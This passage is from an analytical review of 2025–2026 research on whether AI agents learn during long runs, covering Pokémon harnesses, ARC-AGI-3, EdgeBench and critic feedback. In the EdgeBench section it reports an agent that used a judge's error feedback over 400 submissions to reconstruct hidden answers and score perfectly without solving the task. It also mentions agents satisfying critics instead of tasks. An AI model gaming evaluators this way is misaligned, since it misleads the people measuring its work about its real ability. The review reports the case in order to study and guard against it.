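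The new harness takes effect at the next step, and the game continues from where it was. If the agent has spent 30 steps walking into the same cave wall, the Refiner might add a note that the passage is closed and fix the routine that led there. The Refiner might also draw the wrong conclusion from those steps, and Karten and colleagues describe no separate test that an edit must pass before the agent uses it.

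### Milestones and costs

Karten and colleagues tested the method on Pokémon Red and Pokémon Emerald, a later game with a different map and mechanics. They measured progress with the milestones of the PokéAgent Challenge, a fixed sequence of events such as leaving the first town or winning a badge. The sequence runs up to the third gym in both games, with 31 milestones in Emerald and 18 in Red.

Karten, Grigsby and colleagues created the challenge because earlier Pokémon projects used different games, harnesses and scoring rules, so no one could tell how much of a result came from the model. Their first evaluation covered Emerald only up to the first gym. Average human players took 1 hour and 22 minutes to get there. Gemini 3 Flash, the fastest of five models in a hand-built harness, took about 2 hours and 24 minutes on average.

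The later experiment compared Continual Harness with two alternatives. The minimal harness supplied the screenshot, text map and buttons but no memory, skills or sub-agents. The expert harness had a hand-written route planner, a damage calculator, a chart of which attacks work on which creatures, and a list of objectives. Karten and colleagues used three versions of Gemini 3 (Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite) and at least three independent runs per condition, and reported medians. The Emerald runs lasted 24 hours each:

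| Model | Harness | Milestones reached | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | Minimal | 98% | $215 |
| Pro | Refining, from scratch | 100% | $130 |
| Flash | Minimal | 77% | $30 |
| Flash | Refining, starting with an earlier run's harness | 80% | $42 |
| Flash-Lite | Minimal | 20% | $11 |
| Flash-Lite | Refining, all versions | 3–13% | Similar or higher |

With Pro, the two harnesses differed in completion by only two percentage points, which is less than one milestone, but the refining harness cost about 40% less. With Flash, the one refining version that did slightly better also cost more, and the other refining versions varied widely between runs. With Flash-Lite, the refining harness made results worse. Karten and colleagues conclude that a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit from the method. The weak model may have written bad notes and followed them, or the additional tools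 and text may have confused it from the start, but the completion figures don't show which.

The comparison of dollar costs could unfairly favour the refining harness, because the minimal harness sends one button press per step while the others can send several. A ten-tile walk then takes ten model calls with the minimal harness but might take only one with the others. An agent could save this money before it had learned anything. A minimal harness that could also send sequences of buttons would have been a better comparison.

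Karten and colleagues avoid this problem in their main measure, which counts individual button presses however the agent groups them. On this measure too, the refining harness reached every monitored milestone in both games with substantially fewer presses than the minimal one. It closed more than half of the gap to the expert harness. Most of the remaining gap was inside gyms, where the agent has to handle dialogue and plan battles over several turns.

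Both conditions begin at the same point in the game, and the refining harness begins empty, so stronger creatures or easier later stages cannot explain the difference between them. The comparison is good evidence that the package as a whole helps a strong model. But besides drawing on experience, the package lets the agent run code, divide work among sub-agents and have the Refiner review its behaviour. A model can write a standard route-finding program from its training knowledge without having learned anything about Emerald. By the definition of $\Delta_t$, removing that program counts as removing part of the agent's accumulated memory, so its benefit is part of the within-episode gain, although it is a different kind of gain from discovering how a particular gym works.

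The totals also don't show when the gain occurred. An agent that uses 500 fewer button presses than another before the first gym will still be 500 ahead at the third if the two play equally well after that. If the refining agent's advantage were larger in each stretch between milestones than in the one before, the accumulated edits would be the likely reason. A more direct test would be to erase the contents of the agent's tools every few hours while leaving it all the tools themselves.

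### Do the agent's routines get better?

The most direct evidence of learning in the experiment comes from navigation. Karten and colleagues compared the routes produced by the agent's saved skills with the shortest paths, which they computed with Dijkstra's algorithm. If the shortest path takes 20 button presses and the agent uses 29, the excess is 45%. In runs from scratch with Pro, the excess fell from nearly 50% at the start to below 10% fairly early in the 24 hours, and it stayed there.

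This measure avoids several problems with milestone counts. Having strong creatures doesn't shorten a path, and Karten and colleagues filtered out the button presses used in dialogue and battles. The timing also fits the proposed mechanism, in which a routine fails, the Refiner repairs it, and the agent uses the repaired version later in the same run. The minimal agent never called a navigation skill, while the refining agents called them hundreds of times.

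However, the routes may have changed. The main text describes navigation between fixed entrances and exits, but the appendix describes the agent's first trip between each pair of consecutive milestones. If the appendix is right, every trip covers new ground. Dividing by the shortest path corrects for trip length but not for how hard the path is to find. If the agent met a maze early on and an open road later, its excess over the shortest path would fall even if the agent had not changed.

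The curve also includes only the best tenth of the navigation skills. With two skills, that is the better of the two, which on average sits two thirds of the way up the range of quality, while the best of ten sits about 91% of the way up. The curve can therefore improve as the library grows, even if the agent gets no better at writing skills. This matters less for an agent that reliably picks its best routine. Karten and colleagues could settle the question by testing the whole library from hour 1 and the whole library from hour 20 on the same routes.

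The paper also compares how often individual skills succeeded before and after an edit, and reports dramatic repairs to the ones the agent relied on. Some improvement would be expected even if the edits did nothing, because the Refiner tends to edit a skill just after it has failed, and some of those failures are bad luck. But luck is unlikely to explain the improvement in a skill whose code crashed every time before the edit, since it would have kept crashing until the code was fixed.

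Memory played a much smaller part. Karten and colleagues looked at how agents used their notes in the first serious bottlenecks, a cave in Red and a gym in Emerald. Agents that had started from scratch wrote many notes but rarely reopened them. Their prompt always listed the notes' titles, so they may sometimes have needed only the title. Most skills also went unused, and a small set accounted for most calls. Karten and colleagues still attribute most of the difference between the minimal and refining harnesses to the skill library alone. Within a single run, the agent therefore seems to have gained more from building and fixing tools than from remembering facts.

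### Carrying a harness into a new game

Two further versions started a new game with the skills, sub-agents and notes from the end of a successful earlier run. The Refiner was off in the frozen version but continued to edit in the updating version.

On Emerald with Pro, these versions reached 96% to 100% of the milestones at a median cost of $110 to $140, close to the $130 of a run from scratch. Karten and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the results on Red. In the main text, they write that the updating version was more efficient than a run from scratch at every milestone, but in an appendix they describe it falling behind the run from scratch and then behind even the minimal harness.

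The appendix also offers an explanation for the decline. From around step 213, the agent on Red largely stopped using the sub-agents it had inherited. It made few sub-agent calls, only about 6% of them to inherited sub-agents, and the new ones had not gone through the same repairs. Continued editing can evidently lead an agent to discard something that works.

In the favourable result on Red, the game restarts and only the harness carries over, so a faster second run is improvement across episodes. It doesn't follow, as Karten and colleagues infer, that "the refinement signal compounds within the episode." A faster second run would show that the first run produced something useful for the same game, including notes on the same caves. It would not show that the harness was already speeding up the first run, since notes on a cave may be useless until the agent has to go through it again.

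Comparing the frozen and updating versions gives better evidence about learning within an episode, because both begin the new game with the same inherited harness and only the updating one continues to revise it. The updating version matched or beat the frozen one throughout on navigation, but the reported ranges for Emerald's milestones show no clear difference. In the frozen Emerald runs, about 2% of memory lookups went to notes that the earlier run had not supplied, so the agent was evidently still writing some notes, which makes the comparison slightly less clean.

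A Princeton senior thesis on a closely related method, *Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* (2026), found a clearer split between early and later play. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a harness from an earlier run sped up the early game by as much as 20%, but runs with a frozen harness deteriorated as the game became harder. The thesis takes this as evidence that agents need to keep adapting, which is plausible because instructions written for the first towns may not suit later ones. But harder stages slow every agent, so the argument depends on how much less the runs that kept updating their harness deteriorated at the same stages.

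### Games with unknown rules

An agent's performance in Pokémon does not show how much it learned during play and how much it remembered from training. In July 2026, Karten and colleagues tested Continual Harness on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small visual games in which the player has to work out the controls and the goal without instructions. The benchmark has 25 public games with 183 levels in total. For this test, the Refiner also ran whenever the agent finished a level or lost a game, and each memory entry had a confidence rating from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed).

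With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Continual Harness scored 20.54% and cost $774 in total. Hermes, a general-purpose harness that can also save memories and skills, scored 8.25% with the same model and cost $5,674. Both scores were well above 1.5%, the best frontier model result on the benchmark's verified leaderboard by the end of June. These scores are no longer a good guide to what agents can do on these games, since Miessler describes the public set as saturating in *I Played ARC-AGI-3 With My Own Method*.

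The scoring formula is important here. For a level that takes a first-time human player $h$ actions and the agent $a$ actions, the agent earns

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 1. As ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, explains in its documentation, an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. This is how Continual Harness won by such a margin despite completing fewer levels, 64 compared with 70 for Hermes. On the levels it completed, it averaged 1.48 times the human number of actions. Hermes averaged 15.3 times.

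The two agents stopped under different rules, which exaggerates some of these differences. Karten and colleagues ended a Continual Harness game when a level had taken more than five times the human number of actions, or when the game had reached 5,000 actions or $100. Hermes could continue to 10,000 actions, so it could finish levels very slowly, which raised both its average and its cost. The effect on the score was probably smaller, because a level finished at five times the human count scores only 4%, although finishing it opens the next level. Each harness played each game only once, so the size of the lead on any single game means little.

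Karten and colleagues argue that the Refiner turns early trial and error into a cleaner understanding of the rules, and that this explains why most of the gain in score came from late levels. On its four strongest games, the agent explored for the first few levels and then cleared the later ones with nearly full marks. *Schema* (2026), a paper on another agent for these games, describes successive levels as combining the same mechanics into increasingly difficult puzzles, and *Memento 3* (2026) adds that later levels can introduce new mechanics. The agent therefore became more efficient even though the levels got harder, which makes the pattern more promising than a rising score in Pokémon.

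The scoring can still produce part of it. According to the benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each level's weight is proportional to its number. In a game with five levels, the last two make up 9/15, or 60%, of the score, so an agent that was equally efficient on every level would earn most of its points late.

Wasted moves also lower the score less on longer levels. Suppose an agent wastes ten actions on every level. It scores 25% on a first level that takes a person 10 actions, but 73% on a later level that takes a person 60, because $(60/70)^2 \approx 0.73$. Its efficiency seems to have nearly tripled, though it hasn't learned to avoid the wasted actions. The agent also reaches late levels only in games that suit it, and the four games are the strongest of 25.

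Across all the games, 62% of Continual Harness's actions came from saved skills, while 86% of Hermes's tool calls ran code, much of which it repeatedly rewrote and discarded. Continual Harness therefore relied on what it had saved, but these figures don't show how well it would have done without it. Hermes completed more levels using disposable code. A convenient test would be to erase the agent's memory between levels and count the actions it needs on the next one, but Karten and colleagues report no such comparison.

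### Changing the weights during a run

The model's weights stayed frozen in all of these experiments, but Karten and colleagues also trained an open model, Gemma-4, while it played Pokémon Red. After every 256 steps, a second model scored the play, Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied better actions for the weakest stretches, and Gemma trained on them. The game then continued from where it had stopped. All five runs they plotted reached new milestones, while an untrained Gemma made no progress. But they plotted only runs that advanced, and the position in the game carried over, so the curves could hardly fall. A more demanding control would run the model from before this training during play for the same number of steps, with no further training. Gemma also learned from a stronger model's actions, so the gain does not come from its own experience alone.

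*ASH* (Schneider, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that studies videos whenever it gets stuck. The agent is much smaller than Gemini, with 1.2 billion parameters, and takes in images and button presses without any text map. Four copies play separate games with one shared set of weights. If any copy goes 20 minutes without seeing a new key moment, such as a battle with a gym leader, all four pause and the system searches a collection of YouTube videos for footage that resembles what the copies have been seeing.

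These videos don't show which buttons the players pressed, so a second model learns from the agents' own play to infer each button press from the change on the screen. It then labels the videos with the inferred presses. The agent trains on the labelled videos, and all four games resume where they stopped.

Over eight hours of play, the agent reached an average of 11.2 of 12 milestones in Pokémon Emerald and 9.9 of 12 in *The Legend of Zelda: The Minish Cap*, an action game. The strongest alternatives averaged 9.3 and 7.8. The milestones differ from those of the PokéAgent Challenge, so the results can't be compared with those of Continual Harness. One alternative resembled Continual Harness in that the model, Opus 5, edited its own library of code skills, but that agent often lost track of its objective and got stuck.

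The size of the lead is uncertain. Schneider and colleagues also write that no alternative got past milestone 8 in Pokémon or milestone 6 in Zelda, which does not fit averages of 9.3 and 7.8. Their 12 results per game come from only three training runs, because four copies share each set of weights.

Two tests nevertheless give stronger evidence than a milestone count that something in the system learned. Schneider and colleagues saved the button-labelling model after each round of training and tested every version on the same recordings from a separate run. Its accuracy on movement buttons rose from 60% to 81%. Easier stages or stronger creatures cannot explain that rise, because the recordings did not change. The researchers also put the final agent back at the start of Emerald with training switched off, and it moved through the milestones faster than it had the first time. The reset had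 removed its creatures and items, so the extra speed had to come from what it had learned.

Most of that knowledge came from other people's play. The agent's own experience trained the labelling model and determined which of about 22,000 Emerald videos the agent studied. In a blind comparison, annotators judged 94% of the videos the agent retrieved to be relevant to its situation, compared with 8% of random videos.

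## Day-long runs compared with repeated fresh starts

Karten and colleagues compared one harness with another, but they did not compare a long run with several fresh starts on the same budget, which would show whether an agent does better by continuing or starting over. Seed, ByteDance's AI research group, made that comparison with coding agents in *EdgeBench* (July 2026). Each of the benchmark's 134 tasks can occupy an agent for at least 12 hours.

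The results apply only indirectly to vision-language agents. The ByteDance team left out tasks whose main difficulty is visual, especially those that involve operating a graphical interface, because an agent could score low on them by misreading the screen rather than by failing to learn. This makes learning easier to study, but a VLM agent that mistakes a ledge for a path may also write the mistake into its notes, and the remaining tasks can't be used to measure how often that happens.

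### Tasks and feedback

There are 39 tasks in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in optimisation, 19 in professional work such as finance and law, 13 in computer-checked mathematics, and 8 games. In one science task, the agent must use the detectors' data to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task on those for which the team recorded their time.

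An agent can run and test its work in its own workspace any number of times. It can also submit the work to a judge, a separate program with hidden tests, which returns a score and sometimes a list of what failed. At regular intervals, the harness sends the judge a snapshot of the workspace and hides the result from the agent, so the record of scores does not depend entirely on when the agent submits.

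Detailed feedback from a judge can let an agent raise its score without solving the task. While building the benchmark, the team saw an agent make more than 400 submissions to a task about fluid flow. The agent used the reported errors to work out the hidden answers, put them in a table and scored a perfect 1.000. The best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165. The agent improved within its episode by the definition of $\Delta_t$, because its experience raised its score, but it had learned nothing that would help it predict another flow. The team revised or removed the tasks in which it found such shortcuts.

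### A formula for average progress

The team ran five models on every task, three times each, for 12 hours. It recorded the best-so-far score throughout and averaged the resulting 402 curves for each model. On a scale of 0 to 100, the averages closely follow a log-sigmoid, a curve that looks like an S when time is on a logarithmic scale:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

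Here $t$ is the time since the start of the run, $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which it reaches half that ceiling, and $\beta$ sets how abruptly it rises. Doubling $t$ multiplies the ratio of points gained to points left below the ceiling by $2^\beta$.

| Model | Score at 2 hours | Score at 12 hours | $S_{\max}$ | $t_{\text{mid}}$ | $\beta$ |
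|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 | 55 | 0.8 hours | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 60 | 0.9 hours | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 52 | 1.2 hours | 0.49 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 | 63 | 4.8 hours | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 | 34 | 0.9 hours | 0.93 |

For Opus 4.8, the formula gives 27.5 points after 0.8 hours, about 36 after 1.6 hours and 51 after 12.

The formula accounts for at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's average curve. When it was fitted to the first 6.5 hours alone, its predictions for the remaining hours were typically off by less than a point. It also fitted well in smaller experiments of 28 and 72 hours. It could help someone decide whether to pay for another six hours of work on a large set of tasks.

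The fitted ceilings are less reliable. GLM-5.1 has the highest ceiling in the table, although it came fourth after 12 hours. According to the formula, GLM-5.1 would overtake Opus 4.8 after about two weeks, which is far longer than any run in the study. *EdgeBench* cautions that $S_{\max}$ describes the period of the fit and is not necessarily an absolute limit.

### Deriving the formula

To explain the shape of the curve, the ByteDance team proposes a model in which a task is a network of small units of score, each locked or unlocked. A unit might be a test that the program passes or a lemma that the agent has proved. Unlocked units help unlock others, as when a working program makes it possible to find the next bug. The chance that a locked unit is unlocked is proportional to the total help it gets from the unlocked ones.

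Let $x = S/S_{\max}$ be the unlocked share of the attainable score. Expected progress depends on how much the unlocked units help with the locked ones. The team assumes the network is well mixed, so this help is proportional to the unlocked share times the locked share, or $x(1-x)$. Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains to be gained.

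A further assumption turns ordinary time into logarithmic time. Suppose each step up in difficulty requires ten times as much searching as the one before. An agent that searches at a steady pace might finish the first level in an hour, the second after about ten more and the third after about a hundred more. The difficulty it has reached therefore grows with the logarithm of time, and the rate of progress becomes

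$$\frac{dx}{d\log t} = \beta x(1-x)$$

Dividing both sides by $x(1-x)$ and integrating gives

$$\log\frac{x}{1-x} = \beta \log\frac{t}{t_{\text{mid}}}$$

and solving for $x$ gives the fitted curve.

This describes one task made of many small units. An average over many tasks has the same form only if the tasks also reach their halfway points at similar times and progress at similar speeds. But some of the individual curves climb steadily, while others stay flat for hours and then jump. *EdgeBench* acknowledges that if the halfway points were widely spread, the average would still be a smooth S-shaped curve but would not necessarily follow the equation.

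Even if the derivation is right, the unlocked units in it are not necessarily lessons the agent has learned. A proved lemma makes the next proof easier even for an agent that has forgotten how it found the lemma. The equation would still hold if all the help came from work saved in the files.

### The same curve without learning

A best-so-far score can't fall, and averaging hundreds of such scores smooths out their jumps, so several formulas fit the result. The log-sigmoid's typical error was 0.390 points out of 100, compared with 0.404 for a rival formula, the Weibull curve. Only that small gap favours the log-sigmoid over the Weibull family, which includes the curve of an agent that makes independent attempts with a fixed chance of success. The team concedes that its choice of the log-sigmoid is "a mechanistic preference, not an empirical exclusion."

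In fact, an agent that learns nothing can produce the log-sigmoid itself. Suppose the benchmark consists of pass-or-fail goals, and the agent has a constant chance per hour, $\lambda$, of reaching each one. The probability that it has reached a given goal by time $t$ is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$. Some goals are easier than others, so $\lambda$ varies. If it follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/t_{\text{mid}}$, the average over all goals is

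$$\int_0^\infty t_{\text{mid}}\, e^{-\lambda t_{\text{mid}}}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\right) d\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + t_{\text{mid}}/t}$$

Multiplied by $S_{\max}$, this is the ByteDance formula with $\beta = 1$. Other distributions of difficulty give the formula for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and all five fitted values are in that range. Agents reach the easy goals early and the hard ones late, as in Zhao's mixtures of tasks with constant risks. The agents may well have learned, but agents that did not learn could produce the same average curves.

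Best-so-far scores also increase with variation, as the best-of-$k$ calculation showed. For this reason, during development, one agent playing the dungeon game NetHack removed a fixed random seed so that its results would vary more. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484.

### One 12-hour run and six two-hour runs

A rising best-so-far curve could come from repeated luck, so the ByteDance team ran a restart control. Opus 4.8 had 12 hours for each of 17 tasks in both conditions. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files, its history and the judge's feedback. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, and the team deleted everything between attempts and kept only the best of the six results.

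The team compared the two conditions at equal total time throughout the run. At four hours, for instance, it took the better score from each possible pair of short attempts, averaged these scores, and compared the result with the long run. Long-run figures are averages over three runs per task.

The continuous run had reached 43.0 points at 12 hours, compared with 36.1 for the best of the six short attempts. The continuous run was also ahead earlier. Extra tries cannot explain the 6.9-point gap, so continuing worked better than starting again on these tasks.

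The team attributes the gap to accumulated experience, but the long run also kept half-written programs, partial proofs, trained models and the results of long searches. If a program takes five hours to write, an agent can finish it in the long run but not in any of the six short ones. For tasks that took human experts days, two hours may often be too short to complete a good solution, however much the agent knows.

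In one run, GPT-5.5 worked on the gravitational-wave task for 12 hours and raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0, but only 27 of its 224 submissions improved the best score by at least a tenth of a point. The largest jump came between the fourth and fifth hours. The judge's breakdown of the score had pointed to the agent's model of the two colliding objects, which counted for more of the total than any other component, so the agent concentrated on calibrating it. That component's score rose from 64 to 89, which raised the total from 52.3 to 59.7.

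A two-hour attempt would have ended long before this jump. The agent used feedback well, but a new agent given the same files could have submitted them, received the same breakdown and worked on the same component. We can't tell from the record whether the new agent would have taken ten minutes or four hours longer.

### Separating lessons from saved work

A third condition could settle much of this. Every two hours, the experimenter would delete the agent's conversation, notes, code comments and stored feedback, and start a new agent on the same unfinished work. A fourth condition would do the reverse, emptying the workspace but letting the agent keep its notes. The two existing results occupy opposite corners of the design:

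| | Experience erased every two hours | Experience kept |
|---|---|---|
| Files erased every two hours | 36.1 | Not run |
| Files kept | Not run | 43.0 |

If the agent with files but no experience reached 42 points, saved work would account for most of the gap. If it reached only 37, the lessons would matter much more. The experimenter should also try restarts of different lengths, such as two six-hour attempts, to measure how much of the gap comes from the two-hour limit.

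An additional experiment in *EdgeBench* comes close to the third condition. It uses the Ralph loop, in which the harness repeatedly starts a new agent on the same files. Each agent reads and updates a progress file, and the harness adds the judge's feedback to that file before the next agent starts. Each agent could work for at most two hours, and the total was again 12 hours.

On 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with the loop, which discards the conversation every two hours, and 42.6 in the standard harness with one continuing session. GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 and 26.1, respectively. Discarding the conversation therefore did not lower either model's average. Whatever made a long run useful to these models seems to have been preserved in the files and written notes. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two, but repeating it without the progress file could.

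The averages are nearly equal, but the results differ widely between tasks. With the loop, GPT-5.5's score rose from 77.0 to 97.3 on a task about advertising copy and fell from 72.4 to 52.6 on one about a compiler. Each figure is an average of at most three runs, so the comparison could have missed a real effect of several points in either direction.

### Larger context windows

The team also tested how much of a long run the agent needs to keep in its context window. It ran Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with a window of either 200,000 or 1 million tokens. Both versions could save files and notes outside the window. The version with the larger window scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after 12.

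The gap narrowed between the second hour and the twelfth, when the agent with the smaller window gained 1.4 points more. One would expect the gap to widen if the larger window had mainly helped the agent build up lessons over the day. Most of the benefit had evidently arrived by the second hour, plausibly because the agent could keep a large program in its window without condensing it. Lessons from the first two hours may also have helped, and the leading agent had less room to improve later, so the narrowing gap doesn't rule out learning.

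This result is slightly at odds with the Ralph loop, where regularly losing context did no harm on average, but the models and tasks were different. It may also matter that agents in the loop had to write a progress file for their successors, which might preserve information that is lost when a harness condenses a full context window. VLM agents face this problem sooner because screenshots fill the window quickly.

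### Whether newer models learn faster

*EdgeBench* also claims that agents' learning speed, defined as the average gain in score over two hours, doubles roughly every three months. This gain grew about eightfold in the 221 days from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The three-month estimate comes from a line through the two best models at each release date. ByteDance Seed was more cautious in its announcement of *EdgeBench*, writing that the speed of the most advanced models "approaches" such a doubling.

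A newer model might know more at the start. To reduce this problem, the team used only 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, averaging 6.87. This precaution is sensible because a model that already knows a good solution will usually show it on the first try.

However, models with the same first score may not know the same amount about the problem. A first score near 7 is close to the bottom of the scale, where a model that understands the problem well can score the same as one that barely understands it. The model that understands it well may already know a method that takes an hour to implement. If it scores 50 an hour later, the gain counts as learning speed, even though the agent mostly applied what it knew from training.

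The team also found that newer models did not consistently make more submissions across model families, but a larger share of their submissions improved on the previous best. This counts against the idea that more attempts explain the trend. The higher share could reflect faster learning or better programming, since a better programmer is more likely to produce an improvement whether or not it remembers earlier attempts. Running the restart control on each generation of models would help distinguish the two, because a growing advantage for continuous runs would be harder to explain by programming skill alone.

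Another problem with measuring speed in hours is that some agents do more work in an hour than others. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work in teams and ran it on the same benchmark. Teams with a lead agent and two or four helpers started slowly while they planned, but overtook a single agent after about 0.4 hours of calculated running time and stayed ahead for the rest of the 12-hour window.

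All the agents used the same model weights, and a large part of the teams' advantage came from doing more work at once. Across 12 benchmarks, a single agent that could write as many tokens as a team recovered about four fifths of the team's gain but took about three times as long. Faster improvement per hour therefore does not necessarily mean that an agent learns more from each experience.

### Erasing experience and keeping the work

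For a single step of a run, *Beyond Final Scores*, which Li, Yang and colleagues published in August 2026, supplies the comparison that the ByteDance experiment lacks. On AutoLab, an agent has between 2 and 12 hours to improve a program that works but performs poorly. Both agents in the memory-erasure test inherit the same half-improved program, so saved work cannot explain a difference between them. The gain from experience is

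$$\Delta S = S^{\text{exp}} - S^{\text{no exp}}$$

where each $S$ is the score of the next version that the agent saves. This is close to $\Delta_t$, except that it stops at the next saved version instead of at a fixed later step.

There was one pair of continuations per model on each of the 32 usable tasks, so the result on any single task could easily be luck. But with its experience, each of the seven models did better on more tasks than it did worse on, and that agreement is harder to attribute to chance.

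Kimi K2.7 Code was the only model whose average score fell with experience, by 0.013, although it had 17 gains, 10 losses and 5 ties across 32 tasks. The average can fall despite more gains than losses if the losses are larger. For example, 17 gains of 0.05 would total 0.85 and 10 losses averaging 0.126 would total 1.26, for an average change of −0.013 over the 32 tasks.

The incomplete versions behind the large losses may have been temporary. In the instructions that Li, Yang and colleagues reproduce for one task, the agent was required to save each version before running the main test. An agent halfway through an ambitious change could have saved a broken version and repaired it soon afterwards, so the test result would not have reflected the repair.

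Comparing the agents over a longer period would show whether Kimi's agent usually recovered, but the agent without experience would be relearning during that time. The 17-to-10 split across tasks is not strong evidence that experience helped this model, since 27 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model overall, had the smallest positive gain, while several weaker models gained much more. Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that weaker models depend more on what they have already tried because they are less able to find a good approach unaided. That is plausible, but a strong model may also have less room to improve by the middle of a run.

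The models had also gathered different amounts of experience by the midpoint. Opus 4.7 averaged 11.6 scored versions per run and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 2.5, so Opus had produced about six versions by then and Gemini one or two. The gains are therefore a poor measure of which model learns best.

Individual runs show more clearly what the agents had learned. In a sorting task, GPT-5.5 found that sorting the data in several passes scored poorly, but it went straight back to that method after its experience was erased. In a task about speeding up part of a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same plan with and without experience, but only the agent with experience had the settings that made the plan fast. Experience could also mislead an agent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept avoiding a better algorithm because it had been slow the one time the agent tried it.

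Li, Yang and colleagues also compared lessons with files, though only for improvement across episodes. Three models attempted 19 new tasks with help from a task they had already completed. Their scores rose by an average of 0.035 when they received a short list of lessons they had written, but fell by 0.007 when they could instead browse the whole workspace of the earlier task. The test favored lessons, because code for one task is rarely usable in another and the agents had to decide for themselves which files to open. During a single long run, the files contain the unfinished solution and would probably be far more useful.

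## Feedback from critics during a run

On the gravitational-wave task, GPT-5.5 made its largest jump by following the judge's breakdown of its score. Feedback like this can raise an agent's score by supplying the right next move, a benefit that ends when the critic is switched off. It can also teach the agent something it uses later without help. $\Delta_t$ separates these two effects if both agents compared have the same critic, or if neither has one. Most experiments with critics don't make that comparison.

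### What information a critic has

Suppose a Pokémon agent has walked into the same cave wall for 30 steps. The same model may detect the repetition if it is prompted to reread those steps. The Refiner in Continual Harness works this way. A different model given the same screenshots might also identify the cave from its training data. A program that reads the game's memory could report that the exit is just off the left edge of the screen.

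Only the program has new information about the cave. Let $x$ be the true state of the game, and let $o$, $h$ and $M$ be the agent's observation, history and memory. If a critic produces its comment $c$ from these alone, then

$$P(x \mid o, h, M, c) = P(x \mid o, h, M)$$

so the comment cannot reduce the uncertainty that the agent's own records leave about the state. It can still be useful. The agent may have missed something visible in the screenshots, and checking a proposed move can be easier than thinking of one. A different model can also contribute general knowledge that the agent lacks. The equation doesn't apply to a critic that runs hidden tests or reads the simulator.

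A second look at the same images may add very little. *Heed* (2026) describes a test in which a VLM saw two camera images from the last step of each of 200 robot episodes, half of them successful, and judged whether the robot had completed its task. When a successful episode was paired with a failed one, the model gave the successful one a higher probability of "yes" 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

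Critics can estimate progress more accurately when a long task is divided into subtasks for them. *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (2026) tested two specialised models that estimate a robot's progress from video. On long tasks, they scored 0.17 and 0.00 on a correlation-based measure of accuracy, and 0.86 and 0.79 when they also received the boundaries between subtasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general VLM, supplied those boundaries, so the improvement did not require access to the simulator.

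Access to the simulator can help a lot, but only if the agent has a good move to choose. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a robot policy (a model that outputs movements) proposed eight candidates, and a critic used the simulator to pick one. Successes rose from 4 to 16 out of 20 on a pick-and-place task and from 10 to 20 on turning a dial. On pulling a handle, the policy failed all 20 times with or without the critic. The policy itself learned nothing, so it would need the simulator again next time.

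An agent given extra information can also learn to satisfy the critic without doing the task, as one did when it reconstructed the hidden answers to the fluid-flow problem. *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (2026) compares two conditions to detect this. In both, a coding agent revises a robot's skills and notes after each batch of attempts. In the first, the agent learns only whether each attempt succeeded, and in the second, it also reads the program that decides success. The first condition is more realistic because a robot in a real kitchen has no such program.

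### How a wrong critic entrenches an error

If a critic wrongly reports that a door is locked, the agent may write this down and stop trying the door, so it gets no experience that could correct the note. Its log fills with detours around the door, which may be mistaken in a later review for evidence that the detour is necessary. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes this loop in agents that extract rules from their own runs. A stored rule shapes the agent's next actions, and the agent then extracts new rules from the records of those actions.

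A critic that is right more often than wrong can still do harm. Suppose the agent's next decision is wrong with probability $e$. The critic corrects a wrong decision with probability $\rho$ and spoils a right one with probability $\sigma$. Consulting it changes the chance of a right decision by

$$e\rho - (1-e)\sigma$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the critic adds 20 percentage points for an agent that errs half the time but subtracts 4 points for one that errs a tenth of the time. The same critic could therefore help early in a run but do harm once the agent has improved.

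*Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026) shows that the quality of a critic matters when its judgments are used to update a policy's weights. Researchers trained two robot policies with rewards for completing tasks, then repeated the training with an additional reward whenever a critic judged that a subtask was complete. An off-the-shelf critic lowered average success from 60.5% to 57.0% for one policy and from 74.8% to 71.0% for the other. A critic trained to recognise and correct failures gave slightly higher success than training without a critic, at 62.0% and 76.0%.

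Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the Critic Falls Behind* that a critic's fixed list of criteria becomes less useful as the agent overcomes the faults it covers and develops others. Their system revises the list after each round of tasks and uses it to guide changes to the harness. With one model, the success rate on unseen tasks rose from 44.2% to 53.7%, compared with 49.2% for the best alternative.

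### Varying the critic and the memory

An experiment could distinguish a critic's immediate help from what the agent learns from it by switching both the critic and the memory on and off within one uninterrupted VLM episode. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) varied only the memory, and found that summaries of the current episode made little difference or hurt performance.

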